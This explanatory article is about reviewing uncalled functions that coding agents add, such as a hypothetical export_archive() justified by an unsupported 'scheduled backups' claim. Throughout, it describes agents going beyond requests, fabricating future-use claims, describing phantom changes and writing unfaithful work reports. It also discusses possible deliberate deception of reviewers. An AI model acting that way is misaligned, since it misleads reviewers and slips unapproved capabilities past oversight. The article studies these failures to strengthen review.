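# Claimed Future Uses for Unused Code, and Rules That Make Such Code Expire

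## Unused code from a generator that is not trusted

Unused code is code that no production path of a program calls. Most large programs seem to carry some. *A Multi-Study Investigation Into Dead Code*, by Romano, Vendome and colleagues, collects earlier counts, which range from 5 to 10 percent of methods in a set of Java desktop applications to about a quarter in one industrial .NET system. For the .NET system, researchers followed each method across versions and observed which ones ran. Some unused code lost its last caller when the program changed, and some never had a caller because a developer wrote it early for a planned feature.

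A coding agent is an AI model that edits files, runs tests and submits patches (sets of changes submitted together). An agent can add a function that nothing calls yet and explain it with a future-use claim, a statement that something planned will need the code. If no such plan exists, the claim is a fabricated claim, whether the agent made an honest error or meant to deceive. The term covers both because a reviewer usually can't tell them apart, and the unsupported function is there either way. A team that treats the model as an untrusted generator accepts its code and explanations only as far as the team can check them independently. Calling the model untrusted doesn't accuse it of anything, and operating systems have long treated downloaded programs the same way.

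### The export_archive() example

Suppose a team asks an agent to fix how its reporting service prints dates. The agent's patch fixes the dates but also adds a function, `export_archive()`, which packs stored reports into one file and writes it to a destination the caller chooses. Nothing calls this function. The agent writes in the patch description that it is "for scheduled backups next quarter".

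The reviewer can test the function today by running it on sample reports, opening the resulting file, and filling the disk partway through a run. These tests can't verify the claim about next quarter, which concerns what people intend and will later do. The patch looks the same whether the backup plan exists, the agent misread an old ticket, or the agent generated a plausible but unfounded reason. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, advises reviewers not to approve an agent's patch on its description alone.

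Refusing every such function would also mean refusing code whose future use is claimed in good faith. Romano and colleagues interviewed six software professionals about dead code. One had just adapted a program to a manufacturer's 2014 and 2015 televisions and had also added code for the 2016 models, knowing that nothing would run it until then. That claim is about as well supported as such claims get, because the developer knew the product and the year and expected to do the later work personally. "Scheduled backups next quarter" also gives a use and a date, but the team has no comparable reason to believe it.

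### Unused, unreachable, dormant and switched off

A few lines of the reporting service show the cases side by side:

```python
def monthly_report(rows, flags):
    if flags["new_layout"]:       # the flag is off today
        return render_v2(rows)    # behind a feature flag
    return render(rows)
    print("finished")             # unreachable: follows a return

def export_archive(dest):         # unused: no caller anywhere
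    ...                           # dormant, if the body works
```

Unreachable code is code that no input can make the program execute. Strictly, this includes a function without callers, and Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2022) count it that way in *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*. For a reviewer, it is more useful to keep the term for code blocked by the code around it, such as a line after a `return` or a branch whose condition never holds. Somebody has to edit that surrounding code before the blocked code can run, while an unused function only needs a call from somewhere else.

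A dormant helper is an unused function that works and that a later change could use. Some unused code doesn't work, such as two methods that Romano and colleagues examined in LaTeXDraw, an open-source drawing editor. The methods are meant to rescale dots, and a text search finds what look like calls to them. But those calls run only on the contents of a container, and LaTeXDraw never puts a dot in a container. The methods also move the dot instead of resizing it, so a developer who started using them would introduce a bug and then have to work out its cause. `export_archive()`, if it passes its tests, would work the first time anyone called it, so it is more useful than the dot methods and there is more reason to control it.

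A feature flag, or feature toggle, is a variable in a conditional statement that turns a feature on or off. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Dremann and Williams, 2019) gives the example of a search function that uses a new or an old algorithm depending on a true-or-false value, which can be stored in the code or on a configuration server. Teams use flags to merge half-finished features, run experiments, and shut off features that misbehave. Code behind a switched-off flag already has a caller in the program, unlike the code in all the cases above, so a reviewer can read the caller and the new code together before either runs. But an operator can start the code by changing a setting, with no further patch to review. Flags also outlive their purpose. An earlier study of Google Chrome, cited in the same paper, found that 53 percent of the release flags, which teams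 mean to keep only briefly, lasted for more than ten releases.

Standards use these words in incompatible ways. MISRA C, a widely used set of C rules, defines dead code as operations that run but whose removal would not change the program's behaviour. Bagnara and colleagues point out that the aviation standard DO-178C uses the term for nearly the opposite, code that cannot run, that exists because of a development error, and that no requirement accounts for. *DCE-LLM* (2025), on removing dead code with language models, uses "unused" for a computation whose result goes nowhere. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* treats "dead" and "dormant" as the same thing. A team that copied only MISRA's ban on dead code would leave `export_archive()` untouched, because MISRA covers code that cannot execute in a separate rule.

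DO-178C's predecessor, DO-178B, already had a further category, deactivated code, for code that is present by design. Keaton (2010), in *Proposed revision of "6.26 Dead and Deactivated Code [XYQ]"*, a draft for an international standards group, lists legitimate reasons for such code, including that it "may be needed soon". He asks developers to justify its presence, "if only to themselves". That is sensible advice for a human professional, but it gives no protection when the code comes from an untrusted generator, because the generator's justification is also in doubt.

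Unused code can also cause harm. Keaton and Bagnara and colleagues both warn that an intruder who has found another weakness may be able to jump into it. Keaton also warns that in languages that choose among functions of the same name by best match, the compiler can select a function its author believed was unused.

### What a check on one patch establishes

A per-patch check is a test, review or certificate that judges one submitted change by itself. Tests are the familiar kind, though OWASP warns that a passing test suite gives no independent assurance if the same agent wrote the code and the tests. The most demanding kind is a mathematical proof that a machine can check, but even that leaves much unverified.

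*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced proof-carrying code for operating systems that have to run programs from untrusted sources. The receiver first publishes a safety policy, which states which operations are allowed and when. The policy also includes an interface, which gives the conditions that hold when the receiver starts the code and those that the code must establish before it returns. The producer writes the code and a proof that it obeys the policy, and ships both. The receiver runs a small checker over the proof and executes the code only if the proof is valid. The receiver does not need to trust the producer. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered code is still safe.

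Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, gives the details. Both sides compute one logical formula from the code, the verification condition:

$$\mathrm{VC}(\Pi, \mathrm{Inv}, \mathrm{Post}) = \forall r_i.\ \bigwedge_{i \in \mathrm{Inv}} \left( \mathrm{Inv}_i \supset \mathrm{VC}_{i+1} \right)$$

$\Pi$ is the list of instructions, and the $r_i$ are the machine's registers. $\mathrm{Inv}$ marks the points in the code that carry a stated fact, $\mathrm{Inv}_i$; the fact stated at the entry point is the precondition. $\mathrm{Post}$ is the postcondition, which must hold at the end. $\mathrm{VC}_{i+1}$ is the condition under which the instructions after point $i$ are safe to run. The formula requires that, whatever the registers contain, each stated fact is enough to make the next stretch of code safe. The producer proves the formula, and the receiver recomputes it and checks the proof against it. Necula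 shows that if a program's formula is provable and the program *starts in a state that satisfies the precondition*, it accesses only memory it is allowed to access, and the postcondition holds if it finishes.

His worked example is a routine that adds up the integers in a list. The precondition is that the input is a list of the right type, and the postcondition is that the output is an integer. The proof does not show that this integer is the correct sum, because a certificate covers only the properties stated in its policy.

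Interest in the approach has revived because a proof can be checked the same way whoever wrote it. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code, an agentic coding tool, developed a substantial correctness proof for one stage of a compiler under human guidance. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) argues that such output can be relied on because a mistaken or misleading proof from a language model fails to verify. The approach still depends on adequate specifications, though, and *P3* (2026), on planning programs and proofs together, leaves users who write their own specifications fully responsible for their adequacy.

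Suppose the policy requires `export_archive()` to read only the report store, write only to the destination it receives, and close the file afterwards, and the agent supplies a valid proof. The inputs to the verification condition were the code, the stated facts and the postcondition. They did not include a caller, because none existed yet. A later patch that adds one may be short and may legitimately pass its own check. But which reports leave the store, where they go and how often now depend on the two patches together, and neither certificate covers that. The original certificate is still true, but it only establishes what happens if something starts the function properly, not whether anything should.

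Checking the whole program after every patch helps where the policy covers the behaviour at stake. For example, if the policy says that customer reports must never leave a given network, the check would catch a caller that breaks this rule. Whole-program checks help human review less, because reviewers read the difference between the old version and the new. A later patch can add just one call to a previously unused function, and the function itself does not appear in that difference because it was already in the program.

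### Knight Capital, August 2012

The best-documented case of old code becoming active again occurred at Knight Capital, an American broker whose trading made up roughly a tenth of the volume in US-listed shares. The case involved no AI and no deception. The primary account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order that followed an investigation by the market regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

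Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to trading venues. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but chose to leave it on its production servers. In 2005, Knight's developers moved the counter earlier in the router's code so that another application could use it. After this change, Power Peg would no longer stop once an order was filled, but the developers did not retest it.

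In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the reused flag started Power Peg. While trying to stop the resulting orders, Knight removed the new code from the other seven servers. Power Peg was still present on those too, so the flag started it there as well. In about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of child orders from 212 parent orders, which led to over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 e-mails with the error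 "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not review them.

Second-hand accounts are unreliable on details. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues, in an otherwise careful paper, write that the group lost nearly $400 million, that the code had been unused for eight years, and that the group went bankrupt. In the order, the loss is larger, the period is nine years, and the parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO, in July 2013. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges.

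Power Peg doesn't fit the categories above well. The SEC calls it unused, but a flag could still start it. Knight had meant to delete the old code so that the flag would start the new code instead, and nobody there realised that the eighth server still had Power Peg. Power Peg had also been used for years, whereas `export_archive()` would be new and speculative. Even so, a failure could build up in the same way. The 2005 change was harmless to everything then running, and the 2012 code worked wherever Knight had installed it. The loss came when these changes combined with a function nobody was looking at. Power Peg would have passed a test in 2003, but that result would have been useless by 2012. The SEC faulted Knight for having no controls to prevent the activation of code it no longer meant to use, and found that a written rule to retest Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the missing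 counter.

### The decisions a team faces

For `export_archive()` the decisions come in this order:

1. Detect it. Someone, or some tool, has to notice that the patch adds a function without a caller, which is harder than it sounds in programs that look up functions by name while running.
2. Refuse it or approve it. Approval needs a named later use: a specific planned caller, with an owner and a date, that the team can check against records the agent does not control. "Scheduled backups next quarter" has no owner and only a vague date.
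3. Set a date. The team writes an approval record, a machine-readable entry that permits this one function, for this one use, until one day.
4. Renew or remove. Under a sunset rule the permission ends on that day unless someone renews it on stated evidence, and the function then leaves the codebase. Knight made its choice about Power Peg in 2003 with no such day attached.
5. Review it at first use. If the backup job does arrive, a reviewer reads `export_archive()` and its first caller together, as if the agent had just submitted both.

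## How much a stated future use proves

A reviewer who reads that `export_archive()` is "for scheduled backups next quarter" has some evidence that a backup plan exists. The agent would very likely write this if the plan were real, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often it would write something just as convincing without a plan.

### The calculation for export_archive()

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20 percent chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For a piece of evidence $E$:

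$$\frac{P(\text{plan} \mid E)}{P(\text{no plan} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{plan})}{P(\text{no plan})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{plan})}{P(E \mid \text{no plan})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how often the evidence turns up when there is a plan divided by how often it turns up when there is none. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one in five of this agent's unused functions has a real plan behind it. The agent gives a plausible story for 95 percent of the functions with a plan and 90 percent of those without one, since a language model can write a plausible sentence either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A plausible story therefore raises the odds of a real plan only from 0.25 to about 0.264, and the probability from 20 percent to about 21 percent.

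Now suppose the reviewer ignores the story and searches the issue tracker, where the team lists bugs and planned work. A colleague opened an issue asking for archive export before the agent started its task. Say a matching issue like this exists for 60 percent of functions with a plan and 3 percent of those without. The likelihood ratio is 20, the odds go from 0.25 to 5, and the chance rises to about 83 percent. The same arithmetic in counts, for 1,000 unused functions:

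| What the reviewer finds | Functions with a plan | Functions without a plan | Chance of a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| A plausible story | 190 | 720 | 21% |
| No story at all | 10 | 80 | 11% |
| A matching earlier issue | 120 | 24 | 83% |
| No matching issue | 80 | 776 | 9% |
| A story and an issue | 114 | about 22 | 84% |

With these numbers, a missing story is more informative than a good one. The last row multiplies the two likelihood ratios, which is valid only if the story and the issue are independent evidence. Often they won't be, because an agent that has read the issue can write its story from it, in which case the story adds no further evidence.

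The result doesn't depend much on the 60 percent. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) has the nearest real figure. It covers 80,000 pull requests (patches submitted for review on a platform such as GitHub) from before coding agents, and about 45 percent of them linked to an issue. That measures something slightly different, but using 45 instead of 60 only lowers the answer from 83 to 79 percent.

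The 3 percent matters far more. A large backlog contains many vague tickets, and one that mentions backups will seem to match many functions. If 30 percent of functions without a plan had a matching issue, instead of 3 percent, the ratio would fall to 2 and the chance of a plan would be only 33 percent. So the reviewer should check that the issue describes this particular need, that a person opened it, and that it predates the agent's task. An issue that the agent opened itself only repeats the agent's claim, so its likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

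The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. With the same issue as evidence, a team that starts at 5 percent ends at 51 percent, and one that starts at 50 percent ends at 95 percent. A team can estimate its own figure by counting how many of the agent's earlier unused functions had a plan on record. Without that history the figure is a guess, though there is some reason to start low. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something a coding agent did. In about 10 percent of them, the agent had gone beyond the request, sometimes by adding infrastructure nobody asked for. This isn't a rate for unused functions, but `export_archive()` in a date-formatting patch would be an example of such an addition.

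Of the 144 functions with a matching issue, 120 (83 percent) have a plan and 24 do not. A team that requires an issue also rejects 80 of the 200 functions that do have a plan. That mistake may do little harm, because an agent can usually write the function again when somebody needs it. The calculation only covers whether a plan exists. How often unused methods actually gain a caller matters more for choosing an expiry date.

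### What agents get wrong in their explanations

The example assumes that people give a plausible story 90 percent of the time when there is no plan. That rate is hard to measure because someone has to establish afterwards that no plan existed. It is easier to measure how well agents describe the work they have just done, and researchers have done this.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code changes in 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. They scored each pull request on three signals: whether the length of the description suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. In 406 cases, or 1.7 percent, the score was low enough to count as strong inconsistency. The rate ranged from 0.4 percent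 for Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot. The score is fairly crude. On 600 pull requests that the researchers labelled by hand, it identified 55 percent of the clearly misaligned descriptions, and about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms.

Gong and colleagues classified 432 partly or wholly inconsistent pull requests by hand, according to the type of inconsistency. The most common type, at 45.4 percent, was the "phantom change", where the description claims a change that the patch doesn't make. Their first advice to reviewers is to check that the patch isn't empty, which suggests that some phantom changes come from agents that stopped before doing the work. In another 22.0 percent, the description left out significant changes. This type also matters for unused code, because a patch could add `export_archive()` without the description mentioning it, which would leave reviewers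 no claim to weigh.

All of these claims described present changes, which a reviewer can check by opening the patch, so they are only indirect evidence about future-use claims. An agent that misdescribes its own patch seems unlikely to be more reliable about a roadmap it may never have seen, but the error rate for one kind of claim can't be inferred from the rate for the other. Reviewers accepted 28.3 percent of the strongly inconsistent pull requests, against 80.0 percent of the rest. This doesn't prove that the descriptions caused the rejections, but reviewers could at least see those mismatches in the patch. They may catch fewer false claims about future use, because they can't check those against the patch.

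Checking reports statement by statement turns up many more errors. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports that agents had written for real developers and compared each statement with the record of what the agent had done. At least one claim was false or unsupported in 162 reports, or 37 percent. This is compatible with the 1.7 percent above, because a report counts here if any one of its claims fails, whereas the scoring method only picks out descriptions that fit the patch badly as a whole.

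One of the cases involves something close to a claim about the future. An agent had rebuilt a plugin and tested it in isolation, using a mock-up of the program that would load it. The agent reported that the plugin "should start normally", but it hung when the user tried it immediately afterward. The test had passed, but it didn't support the prediction, and the user found this out quickly only because the prediction was about what would happen right away. A claim like "scheduled backups next quarter" can't be checked for months, and by then the reviewer may have forgotten it.

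Yang and colleagues also built an automatic checker on GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model. It compares an agent's report with the record of the agent's actions, looking for kinds of error the researchers had seen before. It found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Given the same records but only a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60 percent. So current models can be quite good at this work when they have an independent record and are told what to look for. To check a future-use claim, they would need the issue tracker or the roadmap. The record of the agent's actions can show that it wrote `export_archive()`, and perhaps that it never opened a document about backups, but not what the team intends.

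### Judging need from the code alone

A reviewer who distrusts the explanation might try to tell from the code itself whether anyone needs it. Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *What to Cut?*. They followed 12,343 methods that agents had added in 1,664 Python pull requests, all eventually merged, and found that only 323 methods (2.6 percent) disappeared between submission and merging. But about three quarters of the pull requests were merged without revision. In the 397 that developers revised, 9.9 percent of the added methods disappeared.

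These rates don't measure how much unneeded code agents write. A method that nothing calls counts as a survivor if the reviewer lets it through, and the study stops tracking code once it is merged, so it misses later clean-ups. Deletion doesn't prove that a method was useless either, since developers sometimes delete a method because they changed the requirements or combined two functions into one.

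Watanabe and colleagues then tried to predict the deletions, leaving out methods that disappeared because someone deleted the whole file. They trained a conventional statistical model on 23 simple features, such as the length of the method and the number of words in its name. It ranked a randomly chosen deleted method as more likely to be deleted than a randomly chosen survivor about 87 percent of the time. It caught 82.5 percent of the deleted methods, but deletions are so rare that about 19 of every 20 methods it flagged survived. A team could use a model like this to decide what to read first, but it has too many false alarms to be a good basis for rejecting code.

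For comparison, they gave GPT-4o each method's source and asked it to predict whether the method would survive review. It identified 2.6 percent of the deleted methods. They attribute this to language models confusing tidy code with needed code. In their example, GPT-4o predicted that a method would survive because it had type hints, clear names and a copying step that avoids side effects, but the developers had deleted it.

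The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one example, and the test was hard because GPT-4o saw only the method, without its callers or the rest of the project. GPT-4o is also an old model, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do. The result with GPT-6 Astra is much newer, but it comes from a different task, checking statements against a record rather than predicting which methods a team will drop. Whatever the model, the quality of a function is weak evidence that anyone needs it. An agent can write a clean, well-documented `export_archive()` with or without a plan, so tidiness has a likelihood ratio near 1, just as the story does.

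A stated future use can also affect how an AI reviewer judges the code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the text around identical code shifted the security verdicts of all eight language models tested. A team that uses a model as a reviewer should therefore have it judge the function without seeing the claim, and should check the claim separately against the team's records.

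### Invented details, dropped plans and deception

A future-use claim can turn out to be false for three reasons. The agent may have invented a detail, for example because patch descriptions usually give a reason and "scheduled backups" was a likely one. The team may have planned the backups when the agent wrote the claim and dropped the plan later. Or the agent may have deliberately deceived the reviewer, stating a plan it had reason to think didn't exist in order to get the function accepted. The claim is fabricated in the first and third cases, but in the second it was true when the agent made it.

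A reviewer can usually identify a dropped plan from dated records. If a colleague opened an issue for archive export in May, the agent cited it in June, and the team closed it as unwanted in August, the June claim was correct. If no record predates the patch, the reviewer can be fairly confident that the claim was fabricated, but the team may have agreed on the plan in a meeting without writing it down.

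The agent may also have dropped a plan of its own. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared what agents planned, did and reported in real coding sessions. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan and a log of actions, the agents abandoned 27.7 percent of their planned steps on average. The figure is approximate, because the researchers sorted all steps into six broad types and used a language model to extract the plans. In a hand check, 33 of 171 extracted steps were not in the agent's text. The plans also covered the agent's own next steps in a single session, rather than a team's roadmap for a quarter.

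What happened to the final reports is more interesting here. The study defines a "repair index", which measures whether a report looks more like the plan or more like the work:

$$\mathrm{Rep} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

$R$, $P$ and $L$ are the sequences of action types in the report, the plan and the log. $\mathrm{LCS}$ is the length of the longest sequence that two of them share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and $|R|$ is the length of $R$. A positive index means that the report resembles the plan more closely than the log. The median was zero across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55, and when an agent had largely abandoned its plan, its report still tended to resemble the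 plan.

This suggests an innocent explanation for a function like `export_archive()`. The agent may have decided to build a backup job, written the export function first, then dropped the rest and finished the date fix, but still mentioned scheduled backups in its closing summary. A reviewer with the session log can check whether the agent started such a plan and didn't finish it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that their result doesn't show intent, and that they can't tell whether it comes from training, a habit of building summaries around the plan, or something else.

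Telling an invented detail from a deliberate deception is much harder, because the record is missing in both cases. Of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, 22.6 percent involved an agent misreporting its own work. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even as episodes of all kinds became less frequent. The researchers used a language model to assign causes, and in 48 percent of the misreporting cases it could not determine one from the log. Two people who labelled a sample of episodes agreed on the cause only 65 percent of the time. Deception wasn't one of the available causes, so a deceptive report would have been classified as something else. An episode also entered the data only if a developer objected, and developers wouldn't object to a claim about next quarter's backups until that quarter arrived.

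Admissions don't help much either. Yang and colleagues built their catalogue of errors from cases where a user challenged an agent and the agent conceded that its claim was wrong or unsupported. The concession helps establish the error but not the reason for it. If the user then asks why the agent made the claim, the answer comes from the same untrusted generator. None of these studies measures deliberate deception, so they can't show whether agents deliberately deceive reviewers about future uses.

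The cause hardly affects whether to keep the function, since there is no case for keeping it without a plan, but it does affect what the team does next. Agents that invent reasons may do better with access to the issue tracker and an instruction to write "no known use" when they find none. Approvals need an end date because teams drop plans. If a team suspects deception, it should also review the agent's other patches. A team that can't identify the cause can still count the false claims, and each one is a reason to start the next calculation from less than 20 percent.

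### Developers who write code early

A future-use claim is not in itself a sign of bad intent. Developers interviewed by Romano and colleagues described ordinary reasons and habits that leave code unused. The one who wrote code for the next year's televisions also described designing whole components early, "because you believe to use it someday". Another usually kept unused getters and setters, the short methods that read or change a single value, in case they came in handy, and often left old code in place for a while after writing its replacement. The six interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts, so the interviews can't show how common these habits are. But the researchers also found unused methods in 32 of the 35 open-source Java applications they analysed, and they point out that developers may have intended some of those methods for later.

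A colleague's claim still deserves more weight than an agent's, even if the agent has no malice, because people rarely spend an afternoon on a function for no reason and will have to face the same reviewer next quarter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a colleague would offer a convincing plan in only 20 percent of the cases where none existed, instead of 90. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, and the same sentence about backups raises the chance of a real plan from 20 to 54 percent.

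Unused code can still make a program harder to understand, even if someone sincerely plans to use it later. Romano and colleagues ran three experiments in which a total of 77 students answered questions about a Java program they hadn't seen before. Some received the original program with its dead code, and the others a copy without it. Both groups took about the same time, but the students with dead code gave worse answers, averaging 0.60 on one measure of correctness that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.75 for the others.

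In the first experiment, 47 of these students then changed the program they had just studied. The dead code made no significant difference to their speed or success, perhaps because they already knew the program. Even so, in 14 of the 132 solutions that the group with dead code attempted, students edited code that never ran. The researchers had chosen questions and changes that touched on the dead code, so the average effect on everyday work is probably smaller. Still, a developer who later has to change how reports leave the system could easily find `export_archive()`, assume it is in use, and spend an hour on the wrong function, whether or not the backup plan was real.

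## Finding unused code and deciding what counts as a use

Before a team can decide whether to keep `export_archive()`, someone has to notice that nothing calls it. A tool can look for unused code by analysing the source or by recording what runs in production. Both methods produce errors, so the team also has to decide what counts as evidence that a function is in use.

### Following calls from the entry points

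Static analysis examines a program without running it. It usually finds unused functions in four steps:

1. Choose the entry points, which are the functions that something outside the program starts, such as `main()`, a handler for web requests or a scheduled job.
2. Build the call graph, which has an arrow from each function to every function it might call.
3. Start at the entry points, follow the arrows, and mark every function they lead to.
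4. Report every function without a mark.

Building the graph is the hard part, because some calls don't name a single target. Here is a small version of the reporting service with eight functions (the listing omits constructors):

```python
def main():
    deliver(monthly_report(), EmailChannel())

def monthly_report():
    return "Report for " + format_date()

def format_date(): ...

def deliver(file, channel):
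    channel.send(file)               # which send()?

class EmailChannel:
    def send(self, file): ...

class DiskChannel:
    def send(self, file): ...

def pack_reports(): ...

def export_archive(dest):
    deliver(pack_reports(), DiskChannel(dest))
```

`deliver()` calls `send()` on whatever channel it receives, so either version of `send()` might run. A cautious tool would count both as possible calls. The Rapid Type Analysis algorithm narrows the choice by assuming that a call can reach a class's method only if reachable code creates an object of that class. It keeps lists of reached functions and created classes, and extends both until neither grows.

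In the example, the analysis starts with `main()`, which creates an `EmailChannel` and calls `monthly_report()` and `deliver()`. `monthly_report()` leads to `format_date()`. `deliver()` leads to `EmailChannel.send()` but not to `DiskChannel.send()`, because no reachable code creates a `DiskChannel`. The analysis finds no other reachable functions, so it marks these five and reports the remaining three: `export_archive()`, `pack_reports()` and `DiskChannel.send()`.

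A simpler tool that looks for functions without callers would report only `export_archive()`, because the other two appear to have callers. The full list is more useful to a reviewer because if a later patch adds one call to `export_archive()` in `main()`, all three functions become reachable, and `deliver()` can then write files to disk as well as send e-mail.

*Fast static analysis of C++ virtual function calls* (Bacon and Sweeney, 1996) tested three ways of working out which function a virtual function call reaches, on seven programs of 5,000 to 20,000 lines. The most precise, Rapid Type Analysis, resolved 71 percent of the calls on average. Go's `deadcode` tool uses the same algorithm to list unreachable functions. It can also print the chain of calls from `main()` that makes a given function reachable (*Finding unreachable functions with deadcode*, 2023), which helps when a reviewer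 expected a function to be on the list and it isn't.

Romano and Scanniello (*Exploring the use of rapid type analysis*, 2018) built a prototype for Java called DCF (Dead Code Finder) and compared it with three other tools on four open-source desktop applications. On average, 84 percent of the methods DCF reported were really dead (its precision), and it reported 87 percent of the dead methods (its recall).

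At those rates, in a codebase with 100 dead methods, DCF would report 87 of them. Those 87 would make up 84 percent of its list, so the list would have about 104 entries, including about 17 methods that the program needs. A team that deleted everything on the list would break working features and still have 13 dead methods left. The rates are averages over four programs, so DCF could do noticeably better or worse on another codebase.

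The 13 percent miss rate is probably too high for a function like `export_archive()`. Static tools tend to miss dead methods when they assume a call that never happens, and nothing in the service mentions this function. False alarms also matter less during patch review than during a cleanup of old code, because the reviewer only has to ask about one function.

### Recording what runs in production

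The dynamic procedure starts with a list of everything in the program. The team records what runs in production over a fixed period, called the window, and subtracts that from the list. Whatever remains may be unused. This procedure suits languages such as PHP and Python, where call graphs are unreliable because programs can load files and choose functions while running.

In *How Much Does Unused Code Matter for Maintenance?* (2012), Eder, Junker and colleagues monitored a damage-prediction system with about 150 users at Munich Re, a reinsurance company. They attached a small piece of recording code to each method whenever the system started, and removed it after the method's first call so that later calls ran at full speed. Excluding unit tests and batch jobs that don't run in production, 25 percent of the methods never ran in just over two years. This is the .NET count that Romano and colleagues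 cite.

Unused methods still accounted for 7.6 percent of all modifications. Eder and colleagues estimated that 48 percent of this work was unnecessary, but they based that figure on a discussion of 27 sampled methods with one developer. He judged nine of them unnecessary, and the researchers added four others that someone had deleted or moved. Counting only the nine would give 33 percent.

Some of the unused methods pointed to bugs. One was supposed to validate a set of data, but nothing called it, so users could save inconsistent data to the database. The program needed the missing call, and deleting the method as dead code would have removed the evidence of the mistake.

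The other project, described in *Dead code elimination for web applications written in dynamic languages* (Boomsma, 2012), took place at Hostnet, a Dutch web hosting company. At the end of every page request, PHP reported which source files it had loaded. A database stored the first and last use of each file, the number of uses, and the date of the file's last edit. In Aurora, the company's customer management system, two people used these records to remove 2,740 files, or 28 percent of the total, in less than a day. They had found no resulting defects by the time Boomsma wrote.

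Boomsma tracked whole files to keep the work manageable, but this misses unused functions in files that are otherwise used. If an agent puts `export_archive()` in the same file as `monthly_report()`, the file loads every month and counts as used, even if `export_archive()` never runs. To find single unused functions, a team needs to record which methods run, as Eder and colleagues did. Both projects predate coding agents and each covers one company, so their percentages are a poor guide to how much unused code an agent writes.

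### How long to record

A window that is too short makes necessary code look unused. Boomsma gives the example of a login page that runs every day, invoicing that runs every month, and tax reports that run once a year. He also recorded how long it took until previously unused files stopped appearing in six Hostnet applications:

| Application | Files | Page requests per day | Time until new files stopped appearing |
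|---|---|---|---|
| Customer portal | 2,422 | 53,495 | About a week |
| Web shop | 923 | 39,643 | 2 weeks |
| Newer ordering system | 750 | Not applicable | 1 month |
| Older ordering system | 3,518 | Not applicable | 2 months |
| Aurora | 9,755 | 60,383 | Still appearing after 3 months |
| Mail archive | 490 | 2,803 | Unclear |

Recording which files run finds more of the code in use when a system is used heavily, but it can still miss some. Aurora had the most page requests, but its staff still reached files for the first time every day because it had many features they seldom needed. The mail archive had only one remaining user, so asking him what he used was more reliable than recording his activity.

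Boomsma also estimated the risk that a file deleted at random from Aurora's unused files would still be needed. He guessed that 5,000 files would eventually run, which would leave 4,755 truly dead. Of the 4,984 files that had not yet run, 229, or 4.6 percent, would then still be needed. Had he guessed 5,200, the risk would have been 8.6 percent. His colleagues reduced the risk by removing whole modules in which nothing had run, after checking what each module was for.

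A job that runs once a year on a fixed date needs a monitoring window of at least twelve months. A three-month window placed at random has a one in four chance of including it. A yearly job could also fall entirely within a gap in the data, such as either of the two stretches that Eder and colleagues lost to technical errors.

Error handlers are harder because they have no schedule. If a failure happens at random, on average once every $T$ years, the chance that its handler never runs in a window of $t$ years is:

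$$P(\text{no run}) = e^{-t/T}$$

If a failure happens every five years on average, a one-year recording has an 82 percent chance of missing its handler, and a two-year recording has a 67 percent chance. Recording for longer is a slow way to learn whether such code matters, so it is better to identify the failure it handles and test the handler by causing that failure in a safe environment.

Production records are weak evidence of whether a newly submitted function is needed. If the backups are due next quarter, nobody should expect `export_archive()` to run this month. Boomsma stored the date of each file's last edit so that developers would not delete new features before they were switched on. This is sensible for a human team's work in progress, but it would also protect an agent's speculative function for as long as it looked new.

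### Unused code and unnecessary code

Whether code runs is a separate question from whether anyone needs it. *Is Static Analysis Able to Identify Unnecessary Source Code?* (Haas, Niedermayr and colleagues, 2019) defines code as unnecessary if no stakeholder has an interest in it. A recovery routine may be necessary even if it never runs, and a feature everyone has forgotten may be unnecessary even though a menu still leads to it.

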